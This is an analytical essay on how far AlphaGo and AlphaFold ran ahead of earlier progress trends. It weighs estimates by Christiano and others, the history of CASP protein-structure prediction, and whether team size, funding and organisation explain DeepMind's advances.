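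Brundage found no Go program of the time other than AlphaGo that used more than about 36 processors, and darkforest was the only one of these he knew of that definitely used GPUs. He concluded that Crazy Stone was the state of the art for a small team with a small machine, while AlphaGo was the state of the art for over a dozen of the best AI researchers with massive computing power. He estimated that the AlphaGo team had 15 to 20 people, which made it closer in scale to the projects behind IBM's Deep Blue and Watson than to anything earlier in computer Go.

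His point about the team holds up well, but his point about hardware is weaker than it looks. The weakest and strongest versions in the table are 987 Elo points apart, and adding a second GPU accounts for 557 of those points. (AlphaGo had two large networks to run, and with a single GPU they presumably had to take turns.) Going up to eight GPUs on one machine accounts for 709 of the 987 points. Going from 8 GPUs to 280, with forty times as many CPUs, added only 278 points, which is little more than one stone, or about 54 points for each doubling. Grace had found gains of around 100 points per doubling for earlier Go programs, though the gains shrank as the programs got stronger.

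AlphaGo won all but one of about 500 games against other programs, including Crazy Stone and Zen, while running on a single eight-GPU machine that a well-equipped university group could have bought. Academics had also tried very large computers before. Gelly and colleagues ran MoGo on 800 cores of a Dutch supercomputer and found that spreading the search over many processors helped less than one might hope, because the results of one playout cannot guide others running at the same time. The machines AlphaGo played on therefore explain little of its lead over other programs.

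Brundage also projected that AlphaGo might reach Lee Sedol's level with just more hardware or more time per move. The table roughly supports this. Going from two seconds to five minutes per move is about seven doublings, which at 54 points each would raise the rating of the version that beat Fan Hui from 3,140 to about 3,530. Brundage put Lee Sedol at around 3,500. But a longer time limit requires almost no extra resources, and it would help other programs too.

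### How far ahead of trend was it?

Christiano made two estimates on the same day in his 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, the first of them in stones. Go programs had reached 4 or 5 amateur dan in 2012, and the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was four or five stones stronger, with one of those stones due to more computing during play. That is roughly on schedule at a stone a year. DeepMind's best later program gained about eight more stones, which put it seven to ten stones ahead of trend. Christiano attributed about three of these to computing and put the remaining lead at six years. He then lowered it to five because he thought DeepMind's way of measuring ratings had exaggerated the margin.

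His second estimate, in Elo points, put the later program about 3,200 points above the best one of 2012, and the earlier rate of progress at about 200 points a year. He calls the later program AlphaZero, but the graph he cites comes from DeepMind's October 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, so the gap covers five years.

$$\frac{3{,}200}{200} - 5 = 16 - 5 = 11 \text{ years ahead of trend}$$

Christiano thought better hardware during play accounted for at least two of the eleven years. After also making some allowance for inflated self-play ratings, he estimated seven to nine years. He then added a note that his best guess, all things considered, was about ten, but did not explain the increase.

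The two estimates differ more about the earlier trend than about AlphaGo Zero's strength. The total gain since 2012 is twelve or thirteen stones in the first and about fourteen in the second, converted at DeepMind's 230 points per stone. At that rate, the first estimate's trend of one stone a year is 230 points a year, but Christiano assumes 200 in his second calculation. That difference alone adds two years to the lead.

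Choosing a different trend would change the result much more. In the five years after Monte Carlo tree search arrived, programs gained about 1.8 ranks a year, or roughly 410 points. By that trend, AlphaGo Zero was less than three years ahead. At the rate Crazy Stone improved between 2012 and 2014, AlphaGo Zero was more than twenty years ahead. Ten years is a reasonable estimate for the long-run trend, but not a precise one.

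DeepMind's ratings for successive versions show when the lead appeared. The last column uses Christiano's assumptions that a program was at about 1,985 points in October 2012 and that the trend was 200 points a year.

| Version | Date | Chips used in play | Elo rating | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, against Fan Hui | October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 | about 3 |
| AlphaGo, against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | about 5 |
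| AlphaGo, against Ke Jie | May 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | about 10 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | 11 |

When DeepMind described the win over Fan Hui as a decade ahead of expectations, its program was only about three years ahead of trend. Most of its eventual lead came in the following two years. Brundage reports that Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was only about a year too early. But Yamashita made his forecast at the end of the fast progress that followed 2006, and Brundage thinks the later slowdown would probably have led him to push the date back.

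DeepMind's statements about handicaps provide a partial check on how inflated these ratings are. It said that the version that played Lee Sedol could give the Fan Hui version three stones, and that the Ke Jie version was another three stones stronger. At 230 points per stone, six stones make 1,380 points, but the ratings of the Fan Hui and Ke Jie versions differ by 1,714. The extra 334 points equal about 1.7 years of progress at the old rate, which is in line with the allowance Christiano first made. However, a stone may be worth more Elo points between very strong players, in which case the ratings are not inflated.

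Yudkowsky did not accept that the jump was so modest. He had objected to stones as a unit, and Christiano had answered that, but he also thought that going from amateur 5 dan to professional 9 dan in four years was a huge leap. He suspected that the programs of 2012 had earned their 5 dan rank under narrow conditions, such as timed games.

He had some reason to suspect this, since Zen reached 5 dan in 2011 in games at 15 seconds per move, and fast games usually favour a computer. But the results of formal matches point to a similar level. In 2014 Crazy Stone lost an even match against a 6-dan amateur but won one of the games. The four-stone wins of 2012 and 2013 suggest that the best programs were about four stones short of a top professional. As Grace notes, the top ranks seem to be closer together than the lower ones, so the distance from 5 dan amateur to ninth-dan professional is probably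 smaller than the eleven steps between them suggest. A gain of four stones in four years was normal for the field, and it looks like a leap mainly because the years just before AlphaGo were slow.

Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page of research notes, quotes another argument for Yudkowsky's position, which is that AlphaGo broke the trend with very little new technology, and that its technical forerunners "wouldn't be smooth precursors on a graph of Go-playing ability". The page also raises the question of whether there was a sudden jump inside DeepMind. Judging by the ratings above, there probably wasn't, at least after October 2015. From one version to the next, the program gained about 65 to 120 points a month for two years, compared with 17 a month on the old trend. One would expect this pattern if the effort going into Go had suddenly increased, but also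 if a team were steadily refining a single very good idea, so it does not decide between Christiano and Yudkowsky.

### Dividing the jump

The old trend would have produced about 1,000 of the 3,200 points gained between 2012 and 2017, leaving 2,200 to explain. Christiano allowed two years of progress for hardware used during play in one estimate and three stones in the other, or roughly 400 to 700 points. Inflated ratings could account for up to about 400. That leaves between 1,100 and 1,800 points for better algorithms, more computing in training and more engineering work, or five and a half to nine years of progress at the old rate.

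Comparing AlphaGo with Facebook's darkforest helps to separate some of these. With 64 GPUs, AlphaGo was rated 2,937. If darkforest on the same number of GPUs was about as strong as Crazy Stone, it would have been rated around 2,000 on DeepMind's scale. That is a gap of about 900 points, or four stones, between two programs that both had a policy network, tree search and a rich company behind them. The 64-GPU AlphaGo also had many more ordinary processors than darkforest, but the eight-GPU version was nearly as far ahead. Unlike Facebook, DeepMind had a value network, a much larger team and perhaps an extra year of work. The comparison favours headcount over computing as the explanation, but it can't separate the effect of the team's size from that of the quality of its ideas.

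Computing matters more after 2015. AlphaGo gained another 2,000 rating points while the number of chips it used in play fell to four, so extra hardware during play cannot explain the gain. But training used far more computing. The first AlphaGo's networks took about 35,000 GPU-hours to train, plus the time needed to generate self-play games. The 40-day run that produced the strongest AlphaGo Zero used roughly a million TPU-hours, if estimates of its cost are about right. DeepMind also changed the algorithm and stopped using human games at the same time, and the ratings don't show how well the new method would have done with much less computing.

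How much of the jump was due to investment therefore depends mostly on the value network. The policy network fits Christiano's account well, because several small groups already had one. The value network fits it less well, because the field had failed for decades to find a good way to judge positions, and money does not guarantee a solution to that kind of problem. But DeepMind's solution also needed 30 million self-play games to train on, which would have been a serious expense for a hobbyist.

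If the value network was as good an idea as Monte Carlo tree search, and someone could have found it without a large team, it would account for about four of the eleven years. Inflated ratings could account for up to two more, leaving five to seven for investment in people, chips and engineering. If the value network was a product of the large team, investment would account for nine to eleven years. These estimates are rough and depend on the 200-point trend, but on either assumption investment accounts for about half of the measured lead or more.

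There is also some evidence that people saw the opportunity beforehand, so calling Go neglected is not only hindsight. Brundage cites Alex Champandard, who said that game-AI experts at a gathering about a year earlier had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. Brundage also asked Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, and Bowling said superhuman Go was at most five years away. Brundage recalled both remarks after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui. Coulom, however, who knew the field as well as anyone, had expected it to take another ten years.

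## Was protein structure prediction neglected before AlphaFold?

The investment explanation fits protein structure prediction less well than it fits Go. Many academic researchers had been working on the problem for decades when DeepMind started, and DeepMind's first team was small.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, also called residues, and the shape into which the chain folds largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) that the structures of around 100,000 proteins were known, out of billions of known sequences. Structure prediction aims to compute a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, usually with help from the sequences of related proteins.

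CASP tests this on proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out, or are about to, but have not yet published. Research groups receive the sequences and usually have three weeks to return their predictions. Independent assessors score them without knowing who made them. The main score, GDT_TS, is an average of four percentages, as defined in *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*:

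$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

Here $P_1$ is the percentage of residues whose central carbon atom lies within one ångström of its true position, $P_2$ the percentage within two, and so on. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) A prediction with 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of its residues within the four distances scores 70. The CASP organisers, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), write in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that a random model scores 20 to 30, a model above 50 usually has the right overall shape, and one above 75 has many of the details right. Experimental errors make scores much above 90 hard to interpret.

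### The record before DeepMind

Mohammed AlQuraishi, who entered his own structure prediction model at CASP13, wrote the most detailed account of these years by a competitor. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), he describes scores on the hardest targets as basically flat for about ten years before CASP10 in 2012. These "free modelling" targets have no similar protein of known structure to serve as a template. Predictions for easier targets did improve in that decade. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction—Round VII* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007) reported better use of templates, and automatic servers that were catching up with human teams.

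A better way to predict *contacts* ended the stall. Contacts are pairs of residues that lie close together in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain. When a mutation changes one residue of a pair, a matching change in the other can preserve the structure, so the two tend to change together across many related proteins. A program can line up the related sequences and look for such pairs. Researchers proposed this in 1994, but for years only about a fifth of the most confident predictions were right. One difficulty was that residues can be correlated without touching. If residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to change together, even when they are far apart. The newer statistical methods considered all pairs at once and could separate direct links from indirect ones.

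The table shows, for the best group in each round, the share of its confidently predicted long-range contacts that were correct. The last row comes from the organisers' next report, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021).

| Round | Year | Correct contacts | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP4 to CASP10 | 2000–2012 | about 20% | little, despite far more sequence data |
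| CASP11 | 2014 | slightly higher | first use of the new statistics |
| CASP12 | 2016 | 47% | the new statistics, with some machine learning |
| CASP13 | 2018 | about 70% | deep neural networks, in several groups at once |
| CASP14 | 2020 | no further gain | groups had moved on to predicting distances |

The near-doubling in 2016 was one of the biggest single improvements on any CASP measure, and it came without an industrial entrant. AlQuraishi thought the gain in GDT_TS between CASP11 and CASP12 was about as large as AlphaFold's two years later, and that it attracted almost no headlines because academics had made it. The organisers considered 47 percent still too low to have a big effect on finished structures. On either view, academic groups had restarted progress in the field before DeepMind competed in it. They did so with a new statistical idea, which had roughly the same effect as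 Monte Carlo tree search had on computer Go in 2006.

### How far ahead AlphaFold was

DeepMind first competed in 2018. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) reports that AlphaFold 1 made high-accuracy predictions for 24 of 43 free modelling domains (sections of protein that the assessors score separately), compared with 14 for the next best group.

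AlQuraishi compared AlphaFold 1's average GDT_TS with the trend from CASP10 to CASP12 and found that it had advanced about 1.8 times as far as a typical round. The runner-up, Yang Zhang's group, had advanced by almost exactly one typical round. AlphaFold 1 had therefore made about 3.6 years of progress in two years, which put it about 1.6 years ahead of trend. AlQuraishi urged great caution about this comparison, because the trend rests on three rounds and target difficulty varies. If the organisers are right that scores had improved very little before 2018, the true trend was flatter and the lead was longer. But by 2020 other groups had substantially surpassed AlphaFold 1, partly by adopting its methods.

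AlphaFold 2 was a much bigger advance. AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) reports that its median GDT_TS was 92.4 and that it was best on 88 of 97 targets. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found only four targets on which another group scored higher. AlQuraishi mentions 93 AlphaFold 2 predictions, so DeepMind may not have entered some of the other nine targets. AlphaFold 2's typical error in backbone position was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021), an account from one of the assessing groups, reports that AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80 on the hardest targets, where the second-best models were below 60. Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, remarked before they knew whose predictions these were that the group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated.

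AlQuraishi had expected slower progress. In 2018 he predicted a median score of 70 to 90 by 2022, and he did not expect most targets to pass 90 until the late 2020s. When he heard that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he guessed a median of about 80. His forecast was about right for the other groups, since the next best one in 2020 was already near the level he had predicted for 2022.

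His 2018 post also allows a rough estimate of AlphaFold 2's lead. He projected that if the trend continued with AlphaFold 1 included, the average score on the hardest targets would reach about 85 in four years. AlphaFold 2 reached roughly that level in two. If his projected line rose at the average pace of the last three rounds, the four years of projected progress equal about five years at the rate before DeepMind. If it rose at AlphaFold 1's pace, they equal about seven. Adding the 3.6 years from the first AlphaFold and subtracting the four calendar years that passed puts AlphaFold 2 roughly five to seven years ahead of trend. That is less than the roughly ten years estimated for AlphaGo Zero, but GDT_TS scores may understate the improvement because the scale has a ceiling and the last points are probably the hardest to gain.

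### Hundreds of academics against about ten people

Protein structure was a central problem in biochemistry, and AlQuraishi estimated that dozens of academic groups were working on predicting it in 2018, with researchers "likely numbering in the (low) hundreds". DeepMind had about ten researchers. AlQuraishi contrasted the field with Go, which had no direct applications and which only "a handful of researchers" had worked on.

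The number of CASP entrants supports him, though it overstates how many people were building new prediction methods. CASP13 had 98 groups from 21 countries, but they were competing in six categories, which included improving other groups' models and estimating their accuracy. Even if only a hundred academics worked full time on the core problem, they put in 200 person-years between one CASP and the next. Ten people at DeepMind working for two or three years put in 20 to 30. (The AlphaFold 1 paper has 19 authors, but some of them probably gave it little of their time.)

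By headcount, the field was not neglected. Kryshtafovych and colleagues thought that the other participants in 2020 probably had far more people and computing power in total than DeepMind did, but that these were split among competing groups. DeepMind's team was larger than a typical academic group, so someone could still call the field neglected by counting only the largest team on a single program. But that argument implies that the field already had enough people and needed to organize them differently, which concedes most of the claim that it had too few.

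### What the field lacked

AlQuraishi harshly criticized drug companies, which he said had spent virtually nothing on prediction methods. Some companies had private collections of structures that, for certain protein families, were at least as large as the public database's, but they did little computational work, and what they did served individual drug projects. He acknowledged that a company might have a secret method but said he had seen no sign of one, despite good contacts in the industry. He asked readers to imagine the reverse case, in which a drug company enters an image recognition contest and beats everyone while technology companies have not even been trying.

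Two years later he explained that he had never expected quick commercial returns. Most of the cost of a new drug comes in the later stages of development, so even fast and routine structure determination would not transform the business. He thought the companies should have funded the work to attract talented researchers, as DeepMind does for Google. This makes their absence look less like an oversight, since a company that expected little profit from better predictions had little reason to pay for them. That fits Christiano's view that a field stays small until people can see what it is worth. It also means the shortage of industrial money could have lasted a long time.

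The field used some machine learning but had few specialists in running it at scale. In *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2019) date the first use of deep learning for predicting contacts to CASP10 in 2012. Their own university group, using deep networks, came third of 98 in 2018. According to AlQuraishi, academic laboratories almost entirely lacked software engineers on competitive salaries. He thought much of AlphaFold 1's success came from the team's ability to train models on large systems. The published figures only partly support this, since each AlphaFold 1 network trained on just eight GPUs for five days. Engineers may have mattered more for testing the many designs that DeepMind tried and dropped.

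The difference in computing was clearer by 2020. The blog post *CASP14* (2020), by an Oxford doctoral student who attended the conference, reports that two of the strongest academic groups, David Baker's and Yang Zhang's, said they had trained their models on roughly four GPUs for a couple of weeks. AlphaFold 2 used 128 TPU cores, which DeepMind equated to 100 to 200 GPUs. That is 25 to 50 times as much hardware, enough to run a month-long academic experiment in about a day. The student estimated DeepMind's total computing bill, including experiments, at several million dollars, but didn't show the calculation. Kryshtafovych and colleagues considered it unclear whether DeepMind's computing was beyond the reach of a normal academic group.

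The field had plenty of people but few engineers, little industrial money, and modest computing in each laboratory. Whether that counts as neglect depends on which input was limiting progress, and hindsight could bias that judgment. The shortage of engineers and corporate research is a better candidate than most, since AlQuraishi described it in 2018, before AlphaFold 2 existed. But he was already explaining one DeepMind victory, and he did not conclude that a larger one was coming.

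### Who made AlphaFold 1 possible

AlphaFold 1 worked in four steps.

1. It collected related sequences and computed how strongly each pair of residues had changed together.
2. A neural network used these statistics to predict how far apart each pair was, giving a probability for each of many distance ranges.
3. The program turned the probabilities into a smooth score that was lowest when the distances in a structure matched the predictions.
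4. It adjusted the angles along the chain, a little at a time, to reduce the score, and repeated this from many starting points.

AlQuraishi attributed about half of the improvement to simple ideas and half to the engineering of the network in the second step. The main ideas were to predict distances, not just contacts, and to use the full set of probabilities to fold the protein. A third was to correct the score for the distances one would expect in any protein of that length. He thought this correction had made a large difference, but when Senior and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell only slightly. They credited much of AlphaFold's accuracy to its distance predictions, and credited those predictions to many separate choices in the design and training of the network. This suggests engineering deserves somewhat more than half the credit. But several groups had predicted contacts about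 equally well that year, so a better network can't be the whole explanation.

Academic researchers had also developed some of the ideas behind AlphaFold. In 2016, Jinbo Xu's group built the first major deep network for predicting contacts. A few weeks before the CASP13 results came out, Xu published a method that predicted distances with largely the same network, and some competitors expected it to win. AlQuraishi believed that Xu and DeepMind had reached the idea independently. However, Xu's method kept only the most likely distance for each pair and used a rather simple program to fold the protein. Zhang's group still predicted contacts but had a much more sophisticated folding program. AlQuraishi thought that if the two groups had combined their methods, they might have rivalled AlphaFold, perhaps by CASP14.

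On that account, DeepMind brought the result forward by about two years, close to the 1.6 years by which it beat the trend. He admitted that the counterfactual is speculative, but the organisers agreed with him about the method's origins, writing in 2021 that DeepMind had built its 2018 system directly on ideas from the CASP community. DeepMind also had help from David Jones, an academic in that community who had worked on protein structure for many years and was an author of the AlphaFold 1 paper. This looks like the backlog that Christiano's explanation requires, since the ideas were already in circulation and a capable entrant combined them before anyone else did.

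### Could money have bought AlphaFold 2?

Jumper and colleagues call AlphaFold 2 "a completely different model" from AlphaFold 1. AlphaFold 1 reduced the related sequences to statistics about pairs of residues before passing them to its network, while AlphaFold 2 gave its network the aligned sequences themselves. A part of that network called the Evoformer repeatedly updates two tables, one holding the sequences and the other describing every pair of residues, and uses each to correct the other. It also compares residues in threes, because the distances between them have to form a triangle, so if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C.

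A second part of the network then places every residue in three-dimensional space and refines the positions. Training adjusts the whole AlphaFold 2 network to reduce errors in the final structure, whereas AlphaFold 1 left the folding to a separate procedure that could not send corrections back to the network. AlphaFold 2 also feeds its output back in as input several times. To get more training data, DeepMind used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, kept the predictions it was most confident in, and trained a new network on these and real structures.

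Some of these ideas had academic precedents. AlQuraishi had built one of the first networks to go directly from sequence information to a finished structure, and John Ingraham and colleagues had built another at about the same time. Neither network could compete with the leading methods, at least partly because both used much less information from related proteins. AlQuraishi's group had also spent two years on a method for refining structures in three dimensions that he thought resembled DeepMind's, and he says its heavy computing requirements slowed them down. This is the best direct evidence for the computing version of the claim, since an academic group had part of the idea but lacked the machines to pursue it quickly.

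But researchers also had to work out how to fit the parts together, and they could not have done that just by adding machines. AlQuraishi argued that before AlphaFold 2 nobody knew what a solution required, so the problem might have taken a year or a century. He credited the particular people on the team more than DeepMind's resources and organisation, and thought that a different team, even within DeepMind, would probably have got a different result. The contest's organisers also distinguished the two systems, and credited DeepMind in 2020 with new insights of its own and unmatched expertise in deep learning. Baker's group reported similar accuracy within a year of the contest, after DeepMind had outlined its approach, which suggests that other groups had lacked the design more than the computing.

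DeepMind's second entry brought a larger gain than its first, which also fits poorly with a simple story about neglect. If DeepMind had mostly been using up a backlog of easy improvements, the first gain should have been the largest. AlQuraishi expected that pattern in 2018, when he warned that a company like DeepMind enters a field for the first time only once and that its engineering might not bring such a large gain again. DeepMind had a bigger team by the second entry, with 34 authors on the paper instead of 19, so extra investment may explain part of the difference. A drug company could also have paid for a team that size to try many designs, but success wasn't guaranteed, and the people who knew the field best expected the search to take much longer.

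## Do integrated engineering teams work faster than academic labs?

At CASP in 2018, about ten people at DeepMind beat a field with at least ten times as many researchers. AlQuraishi called the result an indictment of academic science and blamed much of it on the way universities organise research. If he was right, a field with many researchers can still progress slowly because of how they work, and a small company team can then overtake them.

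### How DeepMind's team worked

In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi describes DeepMind's research as "fast and focused". Its researchers have little administrative work and stay in the same job for years. University laboratories rely on doctoral students and postdocs (researchers on short contracts after their doctorate), many of whom leave soon after becoming good at the work. This turnover makes large software projects hard to maintain, though AlQuraishi doesn't consider it a fault, since a university's main job is to train scientists. Turnover explains less of the difference in Go, where Coulom worked on his program Crazy Stone for years but had no team.

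Universities also reward people differently from companies. DeepMind's summary of AlphaFold 2 for the contest listed 18 joint first authors. In the life sciences, the first author is normally the junior researcher who did the work, and young scientists build their careers on first-author papers. A student who spends two years improving one component of a colleague's system may end up in the middle of a long author list. A company can reward the same work with pay and promotion. It can also hire software engineers, who AlQuraishi found were almost entirely missing from university laboratories.

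CASP itself slowed the exchange of ideas. AlQuraishi argued in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that protein prediction effectively ran on a two-year cycle, because groups guarded their discoveries until the results came out. Academic groups therefore kept rediscovering what their rivals already knew, and Xu's and Zhang's groups never combined their methods. In machine learning, researchers typically share new work within months. DeepMind's researchers could presumably compare results with each other at any time.

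DeepMind explained AlphaFold 1 well enough for other groups to reproduce it, but AlQuraishi complained that its talk on AlphaFold 2 contained almost no detail. DeepMind's advantage came from exchange within the team. A field could get some of the same benefit without a company if its groups published between contests. AlQuraishi had already put together a public data set, ProteinNet, so that groups could test their methods properly without waiting for the next CASP.

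The clearest example of DeepMind's speed is its change of method midway through the 2018 contest. The AlphaFold team had first tried more complicated ways of folding the chain, including assembling it from fragments. They then discovered that they could adjust the whole chain step by step to lower its score, and switched to that. Most of the field assumed that a good prediction needed an elaborate folding program. AlQuraishi thought DeepMind would probably not have found the simpler method without being able to try so many ideas so quickly.

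However, he also wrote that trying ideas quickly takes both people and computing. A group with four GPUs cannot run twenty experiments at once, however well its members cooperate. Organisation may have helped DeepMind get more out of its staff and chips, but we can't tell from this example how much DeepMind would have achieved with an academic group's resources.

### Organisation or talent?

AlQuraishi ranked organisation second, behind the people on the team. He expected the most ambitious researchers interested in protein structure to look to DeepMind before any drug company. A laboratory that attracts the best people will do well even if its organisation is ordinary.

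The ideal test would put the same people in both settings. AlphaGo's development was a rough version of this test, because David Silver and Aja Huang had worked on Go in universities before they built AlphaGo at DeepMind. They made a much larger advance there than they had before, which suggests that talent alone was not enough. But they also had more colleagues and better chips at DeepMind, and deep learning had improved in the meantime.

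Other comparisons suggest that organisation was not the main cause. DeepMind was organised in much the same way for both of its CASP entries, yet its lead over the trend was several times larger with AlphaFold 2 than with AlphaFold 1. Baker's university group came close to matching AlphaFold 2 once it had an outline of the design, so academic laboratories could evidently do much of the engineering. An industrial team may still have a large advantage in the search for a design, when most experiments fail and somebody has to decide quickly which to drop.

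DeepMind also chose problems that suited it. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, has said the company likes well-defined problems with clear objectives and measures of success, and CASP ranks its entrants every two years. AlQuraishi expected DeepMind to look more like an ordinary, if richer, academic group once it ran out of such problems and had to split its staff among smaller ones. DeepMind would therefore probably do less well on a problem picked at random than it did in Go and protein structure.

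### What studies of team size have found

Several statistical studies have asked whether large teams do a different kind of research from small ones. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. Nature published a later version in 2019. They used an index that is high when later authors cite a paper without citing the work it built on:

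$$D = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}$$

Here $N_F$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $N_B$ the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and $N_R$ the number that cite only the references. If the three counts are 8, 2 and 10, the index is 6/20, or 0.3. Wu and colleagues call work with a high score "disruptive", while a negative score means a paper mainly developed existing ideas.

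As teams grew from one person to fifty, disruption fell by 70 percent for papers, 30 percent for patents and 50 percent for software. People working alone were as likely as teams of five to write a highly cited paper, and their papers were 72 percent more likely to be among the most disruptive. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes, so differences in who joins large teams only partly explain it. The pattern held in 90 percent of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were the fields closest to AlphaGo, such as computing and engineering, where researchers publish mainly at conferences, which the data on papers did not cover.

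In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026), Huang and Xie argued that the result comes mostly from the index. Larger teams cite more references, and when a paper has more references, later authors who cite it are more likely to cite at least one of those references too. That raises $N_B$ at the expense of $N_F$. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single authors, disruption rose with team size. They also designed an index that averages a separate score for each reference. Across about 47 million papers, its mean rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

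Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replied within the month that the new index can hardly ever class an important paper as developing earlier work. Suppose 100 later papers cite a paper, but only 40 papers have ever cited a particular one of its references. Even if all 40 cite both, the other 60 cite the paper without that reference, so the pair scores (60 − 40)/100, or 0.2. Obscure references therefore always push the average up, and most reference lists contain many. Of 107 Nobel Prize-winning papers with a negative score on the old index, 106 had a positive score on the new one.

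Both criticisms look sound, which leaves the effect of team size unsettled. Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equally long reference lists and found that larger teams were still more likely to write the papers that most strongly developed earlier work. But this comparison doesn't cover the most disruptive papers, and large teams could be more common among those too. An earlier paper from the same group, *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025), reports that the overall decline in disruption remains after controlling for reference length. It also reports that counting citations for only five years can reverse the result, because small teams' work often takes a decade or more to be recognised. A short citation period cannot explain the disagreement, since Huang and Xie got their reversal with every period they tried, from two years to thirty.

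None of these studies measured how quickly a team reached a goal. They also measured team size by counting authors, and ten authors may be one closely managed group or five laboratories that exchange emails. Wu and colleagues' result is compatible with DeepMind's success, because they consider large teams good at solving acknowledged problems, and predicting protein structure was an old and well-known problem.

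Wu and colleagues found that small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large teams. They suggest that cautious reviewers may be to blame, or that scientists feel bound to the plan in their proposal. If so, the terms of the funding may matter as much as team size.

### Longer funding for university scientists

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding biologists in American universities. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, typically supports a specific project for three to five years and expects results before it renews the grant. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large charity, funds a scientist for about five years and usually renews the appointment at least once. Its scientists can change direction whenever they like, and those who lose their appointment receive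 two more years of funding while they look for other support.

The study followed 73 scientists the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. The comparison group was 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still depended largely on NIH grants. After dropping 49 people with no good match in the other group, Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the prize winners whose earlier careers most resembled those of the institute's scientists. They then compared how each group's output changed.

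By this estimate, appointment led the institute's scientists to publish 39 percent more papers, and nearly twice as many in the most-cited 1 percent. They also failed more often, publishing 35 percent more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier ones, adjusted for age. This suggests that they took bigger risks, and it is hard to explain if the institute simply picked the best people. But a selection panel might also recognise scientists who are about to try something new. The institute's research budgets were also generous, and per dollar its scientists published no more papers than those with NIH funding.

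Students and postdocs came and went in both groups of laboratories, so a university can apparently get much better results without a permanent staff like DeepMind's. The AlphaFold team had a similar freedom to drop a failing plan, and it changed its method during a contest. But the institute lets each scientist pursue a separate idea, while DeepMind had everyone working on one system. Azoulay and colleagues' results therefore support long and flexible funding, but they are not evidence for large integrated teams.

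The benefits also took time to appear. The two groups published at about the same rate for three years, and the institute's scientists pulled ahead only after four or five, so an evaluation after three years would have found almost no difference.

### Attempts to copy the model

Since 2021, a non-profit company called Convergent Research has been setting up *focused research organisations*, or FROs, which do concentrated engineering work outside both universities and large companies. Its founders write in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that each FRO has 10 to 30 full-time staff and $20 million to $50 million to build a particular tool or data set within three to seven years. The case for FROs starts from the same complaint as AlQuraishi's. According to *Focused Research Organizations*, published by the Federation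 of American Scientists, academic incentives work against medium-sized and large teams, while companies have little reason to make things that everyone can use for free.

Convergent Research has raised almost $400 million for almost a dozen FROs, or roughly $35 million each. That is within the range estimated earlier for the salaries behind AlphaFold 2. In an interview for FAS's *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, Adam Marblestone, one of the founders, listed what they had produced so far:

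- a 27-fold improvement in the cost-performance of proteomics, the measurement of large numbers of proteins at once
- the largest map of which drugs act on which targets in the body
- a global atlas of how well the ocean would absorb carbon dioxide if people made seawater more alkaline
- software for mathematics, some of which companies now use to build AI that proves theorems

The mathematics work centres on Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Convergent, a focused organisation, identified Lean as important and backed it before it became central to AI for mathematics.

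The 27-fold improvement in proteomics is the easiest of these results to put in context, though nobody has published the earlier trend needed to say how many years ahead it is. The founders note that the cost of reading a million letters of DNA fell from over $5,000 to under a cent in two decades. At that rate, a 27-fold improvement would take about five years, and Convergent had existed for only about four. Its proteomics team may therefore have kept pace with DNA sequencing, one of the fastest improvements in biology. That would be impressive for a team of at most a few dozen people, but not obviously a jump like AlphaFold 2.

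Running an FRO has proved harder than hiring engineers and giving them a goal. Convergent first set fixed numerical milestones, modelled on those of the US defence research agency DARPA, but found that nobody could predict the right ones years ahead. Its teams now revise their short-term goals several times a year. Some of the scientists in charge struggled to make quick decisions or manage a growing staff, so the founders now recommend executive coaches and early hires with industry experience. FROs can copy DeepMind's organisation more easily than its salaries or computing power. They have attracted strong researchers, but still have trouble matching the largest technology companies' pay for some senior jobs.

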